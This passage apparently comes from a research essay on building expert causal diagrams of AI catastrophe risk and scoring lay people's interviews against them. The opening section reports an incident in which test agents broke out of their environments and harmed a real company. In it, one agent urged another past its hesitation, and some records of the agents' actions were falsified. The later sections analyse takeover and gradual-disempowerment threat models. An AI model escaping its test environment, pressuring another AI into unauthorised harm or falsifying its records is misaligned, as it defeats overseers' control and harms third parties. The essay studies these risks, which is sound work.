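| Correction | Staff investigated an alert in June but let the test continue | Misalignment |
| Malicious intent | No sign of it | Misuse |

No single category covers all of this. "Malfunction" fits the agents' choice of target, but the models were also very good at exactly what the test measured. Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy would need both rogue AIs and organisational risks, because human decisions contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the June alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging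 messages in late May, but the people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not realise how significant those messages were.

Misuse is relevant even though nobody intended harm. OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers may start using groups of agents like these, and it expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. If this one company's forecast is right, the capability that caused this incident will also contribute to the misuse branch, with access determining who can use it.

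A careful coder would record the role of competition as unknown. OpenAI took the affected service offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, which looks hurried, but the dates don't show why it resumed so soon.

The objectives and deception nodes have some outside support, but the account of what staff noticed and decided comes largely from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It says the report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The investigators found small-scale falsification in roughly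 7 percent of the records they evaluated. Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

#### What the diagram was missing

The incident also exposes mistakes in the diagram. Carlsmith's version treats testing as a protection because it reveals problems before deployment. Here the test put capable agents in a position to break out, and they did harm without anyone deploying them. The diagram needs a second arrow from testing, through weak security, to escape. Without it, a coder would mark the statement "They shouldn't even be testing these things" as a misunderstanding.

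The diagram also lacks a node for "AI systems influence one another". One agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company and paused. According to OpenAI, another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The middle nodes for misalignment describe one system with one set of objectives, so they can't show systems taking on goals from each other. Researchers should add the missing node and ask experts where its arrows go.

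With those additions, the diagram can accommodate different lay accounts of the same event. One person might say, "They took the safety off," which belongs at safeguards. Another might say, "It would do anything to pass," which belongs at objectives, and a third might say, "Imagine if crooks had that," which belongs at the arrow from capability to misuse. Under either classification, these people would appear to be worried about different kinds of risk, but a coder using the joint diagram can mark all three as right.

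## Representing gradual and structural risks

The joint diagram still has a single box for structural risk, in which people hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back. This risk is harder to decompose than the misuse branch. An attack has steps and a date, but when a society slowly loses control of its institutions, there may be no specific date when it happened, and some causes of the loss are also its effects.

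### Four accounts

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on an agent, such as a criminal or a faulty machine, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe look at structure, meaning the conditions and incentives under which agents act. They ask questions such as whether a technology makes competition more winner-take-all and whether it creates a trade-off between safety and performance. GovAI's summary of the article gives nuclear deterrence as an area that neither category fits. If AI let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might feel that it had to fire first in a crisis, even though the tracking system had worked perfectly and its owner had attacked nobody.

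*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two routes to catastrophe. The first is slow throughout. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and this gradually crowds out what they want but can't measure. For example, a company can count clicks more easily than it can tell whether its customers are better off. The second route also builds up slowly, but it ends suddenly. Training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and people fix the small failures, so no medium-sized ones occur to warn them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures when nobody can manage without the machines.

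Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes sudden from gradual paths to catastrophe. Her "decisive" hypothesis covers abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have been getting worse for years. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and markets crash. Deepfakes and propaganda have left people too distrustful to cooperate on the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

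One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover from one, since it largely recovered from COVID-19.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which mostly depends on those wages, makes up about 70 percent of output. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but these actions become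 less effective once nobody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

The systems also weaken one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. If the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say this can happen even if every AI system successfully does the job it was given.

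### Would the loss be irreversible?

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". Even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could end that reliance on people. Automated forces may fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse, and a government that can predict unrest can stop a protest before it starts. Anyone who resists using AI also loses ground to those who use it.

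Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' accounts only makes things worse, and that both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He instead expects social movements, conflicts and differences between countries to change the course of events, and some of these changes could reverse the trend.

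Jedlička's criticism is somewhat unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, and argue that such checks can backfire. Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. But neither paper estimates how strong resistance would be, and showing that checks can fail doesn't establish that they will. Kulveit and colleagues also believe people can still intervene now, so their claim about irreversibility applies only to a late stage. They and Jedlička disagree about whether people would act before then.

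Jedlička adds that what people expect of AI can change what happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Widespread alarm might start a political movement, and widespread resignation might prevent one. A complete diagram of structural risk would therefore need a node for the beliefs the researcher is trying to measure.

### Why an influence diagram struggles

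Influence diagrams forbid loops because the probability calculation has to start somewhere. For example, high delegation to AI and weak human oversight could be two yes-or-no conditions, each 90 percent likely if the other holds and 10 percent likely if it doesn't. If each is a parent of the other, multiplying the two conditional probabilities gives 81 percent for both holding, 81 percent for neither, and 1 percent for each case where only one holds. These add up to 164 percent instead of 100.

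Slow changes are also hard to represent because the outcomes in a diagram tend to be things that either happen or don't, such as the release of a virus, while delegation to AI is a matter of degree. Kulveit and colleagues propose more definite measures of it, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the share of widely consumed content that AI creates. These could pass the clarity test, though an interviewee is more likely to describe the change vaguely, for example by saying "It's creeping in everywhere".

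Governments may find slow changes just as hard to deal with. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which officials rush to rescue visibly collapsing sectors while people keep slowly losing their economic role.

The diagram also needs an end point, but the accounts differ on what it is. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), said he has no clear line between drastic and moderate losses and often thinks in terms of the fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. That is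 a reasonable way to think about value, but coders can't use it to identify a specific event as the end point.

The simplest response is to leave the loops out. Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues (1999) did roughly this in *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems*, which compared ecologists' beliefs with the public's. Six ecologists each arranged cards with ecological terms on them and drew arrows between the cards. The researchers then built a consensus model from the concepts that at least half of the ecologists had used. It shows only an ecosystem's components, in a fixed hierarchy, although the interviews had shown that processes such as nutrient cycling mattered. Lazo and colleagues describe what the model represents as "truly n-dimensional and dynamic".

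Their model could show whether lay people thought of soil or climate as part of an ecosystem, but not whether they understood a cycle. A cycle makes up most of the theory of gradual disempowerment, so the researcher can't leave it out of the model.

### MTAIR's Loss of Control module

MTAIR tries to fit these accounts into a diagram without loops. Its Loss of Control module has three outcomes. The first two, slow-rolling catastrophe and correlated automation failure, come from Christiano's two routes. The third is extreme competition between people, which MTAIR calls "Extreme Moloch."

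| Condition | Slow-rolling catastrophe | Correlated automation failure | Extreme competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage | Required | Required | Required |
| AI systems are misaligned | Required | Required | Not required |
| Society depends on AI | Probably required | Probably required | Not required |
| Further condition | Systems pursue targets too far from what people want | Systems seek influence | Competition destroys most of what people value |

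Dependence on AI matters because people who can manage without it can switch it off, or rebuild after a collapse. In the model, dependence becomes more likely with stronger incentives to take humans out of decisions and with faster economic growth from AI.

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't match any column. It doesn't require misaligned AI systems, which rules out the first two columns, but it does involve dependence, which plays no part in the third. MTAIR also has a node for dependence, but that node represents whether people need AI, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether institutions still need people. A reference model should have a separate node for each, to distinguish an interviewee who says "We couldn't live without it now" from one who says "They won't need us any more."

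The MTAIR team says the module's logic is too binary. In the team's view, outcomes should lie on a continuum, and causes should make them more likely without determining them. The module also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others aren't. Leaving out recovery is the more serious gap here, because the module then assumes an answer to the question on which Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues.

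### Copying variables over time

One way to handle a loop is to give each variable a separate node for each period, so that the loop becomes a series of arrows that all run forward in time. Lumina's software can accept a loop with a time lag in this way.

Some invented rules show how it works. Let D be the share of decisions that people delegate to AI and O the strength of their oversight, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Delegation starts at 0.20 and oversight at 0.90. In each period, delegation grows by 0.3 times the missing oversight, perhaps because nobody is checking whether a decision should stay with a person. Oversight falls by 0.2 times delegation, perhaps because people lose the skills they would need to check the machines:

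Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + 0.3 × (1 − Oₜ)

Oₜ₊₁ = Oₜ − 0.2 × Dₜ

In the first period, delegation grows by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, and oversight falls by 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. The next period applies the same rules to the new values.

| Period | Delegation | Growth | Oversight | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.030 | 0.86 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.042 | 0.81 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.76 | 0.054 |

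Each step is larger than the one before, although the rules never change and nothing dramatic happens. If the same rules continue to apply, people have delegated everything by the ninth period and have no oversight left by the tenth.

As one pair of arrows, the loop looks like this:

```
                lowers
  delegation ------------> oversight
      ^                        |
      |         lowers         |
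      +------------------------+
```

With a node for each period, it looks like this:

```
               start        1          2          3

  delegation   0.20 ----> 0.23 ----> 0.27 ----> 0.33
                    \  /       \  /       \  /
                     \/         \/         \/
                     /\         /\         /\
                    /  \       /  \       /  \
  oversight    0.90 ----> 0.86 ----> 0.81 ----> 0.76
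```

The second drawing is a valid influence diagram. Every node's parents are in the previous period, so experts could assign probabilities without getting a total of 164 percent. They could also say when an intervention would come too late.

But the diagram has grown from two nodes and two arrows to eight nodes and twelve arrows. A diagram with fifteen variables and ten periods would have 165 nodes, counting the starting values. Experts would also have to agree on the length of a period, which might be a fraction of a second for trading software and several years for a parliament.

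The copies of the loop for each period don't help a coder. An interviewee who says, "The more we let it do, the less we understand, so we let it do even more," has described the whole loop without saying which period she means. The coder should match her remark to the single pair of arrows, since the copies are needed only for calculations.

### Causal loop diagrams

That pair alone forms a small causal loop diagram, a format that allows loops and gives each arrow a sign showing whether more of the cause raises or lowers the effect. A loop with an even number of "lowers" arrows is reinforcing, so a change in any part of it comes back as a further change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is balancing and resists the change. Delegation and oversight have two "lowers" arrows between them, so their loop is reinforcing.

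A longer example comes from *Memetic Capture* (2026), which builds on Kulveit and colleagues' account. In this example, a culture that no longer serves people leads to politics that doesn't serve them either. This politics produces poor economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption, which further distorts culture. *Memetic Capture* treats culture as the entry point, but a loop diagram doesn't show where the process began, so someone who thinks it starts with the economy can accept the same arrows.

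In this format, Jedlička's objection is that the diagram lacks balancing loops. For example, delegation could lower oversight, weaker oversight could allow more accidents, and the accidents could alarm the public, which would then demand less delegation. This loop has three "lowers" arrows (delegation to oversight, oversight to accidents, and alarm to delegation). Once the diagram includes it, Jedlička might accept the same arrows as Kulveit and colleagues and disagree with them only about which loop is stronger.

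They can't tell from the drawing which is. A researcher could turn the drawing into a fuzzy cognitive map by putting a numerical weight on each arrow, then compute where the values settle. But the result would depend on weights that nobody has measured.

The main extra work for coders is deciding how much of a loop an interviewee has described. "If it does everything, we'll forget how to check it" describes one arrow. The interviewer can ask what would happen next, without suggesting an answer, to see whether the person completes the loop. The coding scheme should separate people who mention neither arrow, people who mention one, and people who see that the process reinforces itself.

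### Stock-and-flow models

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. A stock-and-flow model represents this kind of process directly. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, like the gas in the atmosphere, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to or reduces it. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of this kind to test her hypothesis.

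The distinction matters for remedies. Suppose a government freezes delegation at 0.33 after the third period of the invented example. Under the rules above, that level of delegation would still reduce oversight by 0.066 every period, and no oversight would be left after twelve more. An interviewee might still expect the freeze to solve the problem, because delegation is no longer rising.

If the model also had a repair flow, in which people restore half of the missing oversight each period, freezing delegation at 0.33 would let oversight climb back to about 0.87. Even without the freeze, oversight would never fall below 0.60, because at that level repair restores 0.20 per period (half of the missing 0.40), which offsets the 0.20 lost under full delegation. A simple arrow from delegation to oversight would be the same in all these cases, so it can't show whether the interviewee's remedy would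 work.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, have published a more elaborate model of this kind. It links human capability H with the share of tasks delegated to AI, D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which happens only on tasks people still do themselves and is slow for people with little skill to build on. The second is forgetting. In a separate equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people and when other people are delegating. The system has two stable states, one in which people keep all their skills and delegate nothing, and one in which they delegate everything and have no skills left.

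In Park and colleagues' simulations, average human capability falls abruptly as AI capability rises. It stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80 on their scale, but is about 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85 and only 0.16 at 0.90. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves a similar result for its own model, in which a tipping point separates two possible long-run outcomes and delegation can bring short-term gains and long-term losses.

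The evidence for Park and colleagues' model is limited. They set the rate of forgetting from studies of students, doctors, GPS users and pilots. In one study, endoscopists' adenoma detection rate fell by 21 percent relative to their earlier rate when AI was removed after twelve weeks of use. But Park and colleagues fitted one parameter to one observation in each field, so the model was almost certain to fit, and they acknowledge that this rules out a statistical test. A stronger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted these scores well with only three parameters, but much else changed in those countries' schools between 2003 and 2022.

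Whether the loss is nearly permanent depends largely on ε, which represents people's ability to relearn a skill from almost nothing. Park and colleagues set ε at 0.01, so relearning from zero starts about a hundred times more slowly than the basic learning rate. If ε were 0.1, it would start about ten times more slowly. The right value depends on how well teachers, books or the AI systems themselves could restore a lost skill, which nobody has measured for a whole society. By the model's benchmark scores, AI passed the danger point of 0.85 with GPT-4 in March 2023.

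Skill is also different from influence, since citizens could keep all their abilities and still have little power over a state that relies on taxes from AI companies. The model covers one mechanism within gradual disempowerment, but it does suggest that governments could help preserve skills by requiring people to do some tasks without AI. In a simulation where people had to perform a fifth of their tasks this way, they kept 92 percent more capability than in the baseline.

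A coder would use little of a stock-and-flow model, because interviewees don't state rates and experts haven't agreed on the numbers it needs. It is most useful for writing the coding notes. If the model shows that a freeze may not be enough, the interviewer can ask people who suggest one whether they think it would restore control or only slow its loss.

### Threshold nodes

The last repair turns the slow process back into an event by adding a node such as "oversight can no longer be restored". The gradual changes all come before this node, and only this node has an arrow to catastrophe. MTAIR does something similar by treating its outcomes as points of no return.

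*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Measuring low influence at one time can't establish the second condition. The permanent disempowerment node therefore needs both conditions, joined by an AND gate, and a coder should not code it as present when someone says only that people will have less say.

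In the invented example, suppose people can restore oversight only while it is at least 0.50. Under the original rules, oversight crosses that threshold in the seventh period, when it drops from 0.52 to 0.39. People living through that period might notice nothing unusual, because the drop of about 0.12 is similar to the drops in the periods before (0.10) and after (0.15). The clairvoyant in the clarity test could name the date of the crossing because she can see the future, but anyone else could be sure only after trying to restore oversight and failing.

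With the repair flow, oversight levels off at 0.60 and never crosses the threshold. It would cross only if people restored less than 40 percent of the missing oversight each period. In terms of this simplified model, Kulveit and colleagues expect repair to be too weak, and Jedlička thinks they have underestimated it. Neither side can supply the figure. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves their values to other work.

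A threshold node gives the diagram the definite endpoint it needs and lets experts mark irreversibility as disputed without rejecting the rest. But it can also lead coders to infer thresholds that interviewees didn't mean. For example, "You'd never get people to give it up" could mean that taking control back would be impossible or just that it would be unpopular, so the interviewer has to ask which.

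### Filling in the structural box

For interviews, the best combination is a causal loop diagram that ends in a threshold node. Copies over time and stock-and-flow models can stay in the background, where experts use them to check whether the loops behave as they expect. A small version looks like this:

```
competition -----> delegation <------ public alarm
                    |   |  ^                ^
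                    |   v  |                |
                    | oversight ------------+
                    v   ^  |
    institutions' need  |  |
        for people -----+  |
                           v
          oversight can no longer be restored
                           |
                           v
               permanent loss of control
```

Competition increases delegation to AI. Delegation reduces oversight directly, and it also reduces institutions' need for people, which had given institutions a reason to accept oversight. Weak oversight increases delegation further, but it also causes accidents that alarm the public, and public alarm reduces delegation. Kasirzadeh's scenario would need one more arrow, from a shock such as a cyberattack to the threshold node, because a shock may be enough to push a society past a threshold it is already close to.

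Because of its loops, the diagram is no longer a strict influence diagram, and this part must be unrolled before anyone can attach probabilities to it. This is acceptable because the model has to work without agreed probabilities anyway. Chin's flowchart of gradual loss of control, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids loops by following a single route.

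These invented remarks show what a coder could do with it:

| Remark | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| "Every firm will use it because the others do" | Competition → delegation |
| "The less we check, the more we'll hand over" | Oversight → delegation, one half of the loop |
| "Why would they listen to us if they don't need us?" | Institutions' need for people → oversight |
| "People will be out on the streets before it gets that far" | Public alarm → delegation |
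| "By then it'll be too late to go back" | The threshold node |
| "It'll just creep up on us" | No arrow yet |

The fourth remark matches an arrow that Jedlička thinks other experts have neglected. If the diagram had only reinforcing loops, the remark would have counted as a denial of the danger. The last remark describes how fast the change happens but not its cause, so the interviewer should ask what is creeping up and what keeps it going.

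## Comparing what lay people say with the model

Once a single diagram has nodes for misalignment, misuse and structural risk, a researcher can start comparing interviews with it. Matching a remark to an arrow is relatively easy, but scoring a whole interview fairly is harder because the score depends on the model as well as the speaker.

### Interviewing without showing the diagram

The researcher needs a nearly finished expert diagram before designing the interview, but the interviewee never sees it. *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) says the interviewer should introduce as few outside ideas and terms as possible. Someone who has just seen an arrow from competition to testing might mention that link without having thought of it before.

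Recruitment can also reveal the topic. When Lazo and colleagues recruited lay people for focus groups about ecosystems, they said only that the group would discuss "local policy issues". An invitation to talk about "new technology" would keep people from reading up on AI beforehand, and might attract fewer people who already worry about it.

The interview should begin with open questions and become more specific. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) asks how existing AI systems could put the respondent at risk. That question is too narrow for catastrophe, which would probably involve future systems and harm far more people. "How could AI become dangerous, if at all?" is better. The interviewer can then ask "How would that happen?", "What would happen next?" and "What could anyone do about it?" *Surveys Considered Harmful?* also asks separately for stories that respondents have heard from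 other people. This is worth copying because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so most beliefs about one must come from news, films and friends.

Towards the end, the interviewer asks about any main part of the diagram that the person hasn't mentioned, such as criminals who use AI. Someone who leaves a topic out may still have views on it. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, notes that people often have trouble putting their perceptions of a new technology into words. The coder marks answers to these questions as prompted and scores them separately.

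### From transcript to claims

Suppose an interviewee makes these three remarks:

- "Companies will put it in charge because it is cheaper, then we can't switch it off."
- "Terrorists will use it to make a virus."
- "It will wake up and hate us."

The coder splits what people say into claims, each with one cause and one effect. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, which compared interviews with a tablet program for drawing mental models, stored Nile perch fishers' beliefs in a similar format, where each connection had its own row with a starting point, an endpoint and a weight. The table below replaces the weight with the interviewer's follow-up question and the answer.

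| Claim | Cause | Effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | AI is cheaper | Companies put it in charge | – |
| Switch-off | AI is in charge | People can't switch it off | "Why couldn't we?" "Everything would be running on it." |
| Virus | Terrorists use AI | They make a virus | – |
| Hatred | AI wakes up | It hates us | "Could it be dangerous without hating us?" "No, why would it bother?" |

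Without the follow-up questions, the coder would have to guess what the speaker meant. "We can't switch it off" could refer to a system that resists or to a society that depends on the system. "It will hate us" could be a figurative way of saying that an AI might have the wrong objectives, but the speaker's answer shows she thinks hatred is necessary. The coder also shouldn't fill in steps the speaker didn't mention. This speaker never says that the terrorists release the virus, so the "release" node stays unmarked.

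Two coders should separately code some of the same transcripts. Health researchers who sort interview statements into fixed categories have found that agreement varies greatly. In *A cross-country comparison of intensive care physicians' beliefs about their transfusion behaviour*, the rate at which both coders picked out the same quotation and put it in the same category ranged from 33 to 100 percent across twelve categories, and "knowledge" was among the lowest.

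High agreement can also mislead, because coders who work together may develop the same habits. In *Barriers and enablers to shared decision-making in assessment and management of risk*, agreement was at least 85 percent in every category. But an outside expert who didn't know the intended categories put only 13 of 24 beliefs from hypothetical questions in the same category as the researchers, compared with 15 of 21 from the other questions. The numbers are small, but hypothetical answers may be harder to categorize, and an interview about AI catastrophe consists almost entirely of them. A research team should therefore have someone who didn't write the coding scheme try to use it.

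### One speaker and three models

The next table matches the four claims to Carlsmith's premises, to MTAIR after pruning, and to the joint diagram.

| Claim | Carlsmith's premises | MTAIR | Joint diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Premise 2, incentives | Incentives to take people out of decisions | Delegation |
| Switch-off | No match | Dependence on AI | Oversight |
| Virus | No match | No match | Malicious intent, attackers' capability |
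| Hatred | No match | Misaligned AI, but for the wrong reason | AI's objectives, but for the wrong reason |

The switch-off claim doesn't fit premise 5, in which humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek it, because the speaker describes people who can't manage without a system that may be doing its job perfectly well. The virus claim is outside Carlsmith's subject, and it doesn't fit MTAIR because the terrorists in it haven't gained a decisive strategic advantage.

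The hatred claim contains a mistake by the standard of these models. In Carlsmith's account, a system can seek power without having any feelings about people, but he explains this in his prose, not in the six premises. A coder who used only the premises could not record the speaker's one clear misconception.

### When a claim matches nothing

A lay claim that matches nothing in the model isn't necessarily an error. Lazo and colleagues report that an earlier team coded its radon interviews not only for misconceptions but also for correct beliefs that were imprecise or not very relevant, background beliefs and value judgements. A study of AI also needs a code for pathways missing from the model, because experts overlook things too. Bostrom gives human error as an example of what they sometimes leave out of a risk assessment.

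Three rules, applied in this order, would deal with most unmatched claims:

1. Separate the value judgements. One argument that Koçak and colleagues extracted from podcasts is that extinction through AI would be less bad than extinction through a biological disaster, which would kill everything on Earth. Biologists can assess whether such a disaster would kill everything. The coder should record which extinction the speaker thinks is worse but not score it.

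2. Set aside claims about the debate. Another argument in the same collection attributes talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about their status. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous.

3. Send the remaining claims to the relevant expert panel, mixed with claims from published work so that the experts can't tell which came from lay people. If the experts accept a claim, the researcher adds it to the model and rescores every interview. If they reject it, the coder records a misconception. If they are divided, the researcher adds it as a disputed arrow.

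Under the third rule, the virus claim would count as a gap in Carlsmith's premises and in MTAIR, because biosecurity specialists already study this pathway. The researcher shouldn't require a minimum number of people to mention a pathway before sending it to the panel. For example, only one speaker in Koçak and colleagues' collection argued that dependence on AI could make people forget how to maintain civilisation, but this is close to the loss of skills that Park and colleagues model.

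The rules won't settle every case. The panel may reject the idea that an AI must hate people to harm them, but be unsure whether an AI could become conscious. If a lay person's statement combines the two ideas, the coder should then mark only the part about hatred as mistaken.

### Scoring disputed nodes

The switch-off claim does match a node in two of the models, but experts disagree about whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Because the arrow is disputed, a coder can't mark this speaker as correct or mistaken.

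The coder can still score whether someone knows about the dispute. Near the end of the interview, the interviewer could ask, "Do you think people who study AI agree about that?" A person who thinks the matter is settled would get no points, one who knows that experts disagree would get one, and one who can also give a reason for the other side would get two. This speaker, for example, might say that companies could keep a manual system ready as a backup. She would get no points for her own position, whichever side she takes.

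The question has to come late because it hints that experts might disagree. The coder should also record the speaker's position, even though it isn't scored, so that the team can rescore the old transcripts without interviewing everyone again if the experts later agree.

### Completeness, accuracy and specificity

For *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (1992), Maharik and Fischhoff interviewed 30 lay activists and compared their beliefs with an expert model, looking at content as well as several statistical measures. They found a complex pattern of strengths and weaknesses that a single overall score would have hidden.

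For AI, completeness, accuracy and specificity would each measure something different. The formulas below are working definitions. Other researchers could reasonably count differently, so a team should publish its own definitions before it starts coding.

Completeness = nodes the speaker mentions / nodes in the model

Accuracy = correct claims / (correct claims + mistaken claims)

Specificity = matched claims that needed no follow-up / all matched claims

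Completeness counts a node even when someone mentions it for the wrong reason. Accuracy excludes unmatched and disputed claims. Specificity is lower for people who speak in generalities, such as those Bostrom describes as attributing global warming to "pollution".

Calculating completeness requires a fixed list of nodes for each model. For Carlsmith, the nodes are the six premises. For MTAIR, the example uses eight: fast progress, deception, course correction, misaligned AI, influence-seeking, decisive advantage, incentives to remove people from decisions, and dependence. For the joint diagram, it uses twelve: competition, capability, security, regulation, AI's objectives, deception, power-seeking, malicious intent, attackers' capability, release, delegation, and oversight.

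| Measure | Carlsmith's premises | MTAIR | Joint diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Accuracy | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Specificity | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Claims with no match | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

When compared with Carlsmith's premises, the speaker makes one sensible point about business and then goes off topic. More of what she says fits the joint diagram. She touches on all three of its pathways and has one misconception, about what would motivate an AI. A communicator using the premises might therefore send her a general introduction to AI risk, while one using the joint diagram would only need to explain that a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone.

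Much of this would be lost if only the percentages were reported. Her accuracy is highest for the model that covers the least of what she said, because only one of her claims counts toward that score. Only the joint diagram includes her remark about terrorists, but it also has more nodes for her to miss, so her completeness is nearly the same for it as for MTAIR. Researchers should therefore publish the counts and the unmatched claims along with the percentages.

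The 42 percent is also hard to judge, because few people would list twelve causes in an ordinary conversation. The team could get a benchmark by giving the same interview to several experts who didn't help draw the diagram. If those experts typically mentioned seven of the twelve nodes without prompting, this speaker's five would look respectable.

### What interviews with the public have found

The mental-models method is well established, and *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* found more than 100 papers that had used it by early 2014. The thesis *Public perceptions of the risks of an unfamiliar technology* extended the method to a technology that most people know little about, nuclear energy sources on space missions, starting with a model of the physical processes that could cause harm. A search found no interview study that compared lay beliefs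 about AI catastrophe with an expert causal model.

The closest work is by the FrameWorks Institute (2021), a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. It interviewed 25 people across the United States over Zoom in October 2020. It looked for the deep, often unspoken assumptions behind what they said about technology, and compared these with a "field story", its summary of what specialists wanted the public to understand. To write that summary, its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 11 researchers and advocates, and held a feedback session, paying particular attention to policing, child welfare and health care. The field story was therefore a set of key ideas about AI's social effects and did not include a diagram of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

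How a lay belief is judged depends on the standard it is compared with. In *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues (2021) describe two mindsets that they believe derail public discussion. In one, people assume AI is virtuous and don't question its biases. In the other, they assume technology is competing with people and will eventually take over. The takeover mindset is an obstacle for a communicator who wants the public to think about biased policing software. But in a reference model for AI catastrophe, a takeover is one of the outcomes, so an interviewer would want to know how the person thinks it would happen.

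These interviews also took place two years before ChatGPT appeared. The later work in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) included 8,255 people. Its short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments tested ways of talking about AI, but did not compare people's causal beliefs with a model.

Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators* (2024). The interviewers could change the order of the questions to follow the conversation, as in a mental-models interview. Ethics and what makes humans different from machines were central themes in both groups. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, both groups also thought that AI reflects its creators' values and biases, and participants raised concerns about development for profit. A coder might match some of these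 remarks to competition or oversight, but Jensen and colleagues compared the two groups' themes, which doesn't show whether either group connected them to a catastrophe.

Some people describe such fears without being interviewed. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a user who worries that a chatbot's instinct is to "catalog my weaknesses", and that more powerful systems with the same tendency might use people instead of helping them. A coder could match this worry to AI's objectives and capability, and the worry doesn't depend on the AI hating anyone. Another post describes a future in which humans "die out from AI", but gives no cause for that outcome. A researcher can't ask the writer of an old post what would lead to the outcome, and people who post about their fears are unlikely to be typical of the public.

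Experts have had more chances than lay people to explain their views. Field mentions structured interviews in which Vael Gates asked around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed the public and AI experts, and also interviewed experts in depth. In its surveys, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Despite this gap in attitudes, the two groups could still agree about what might go wrong.

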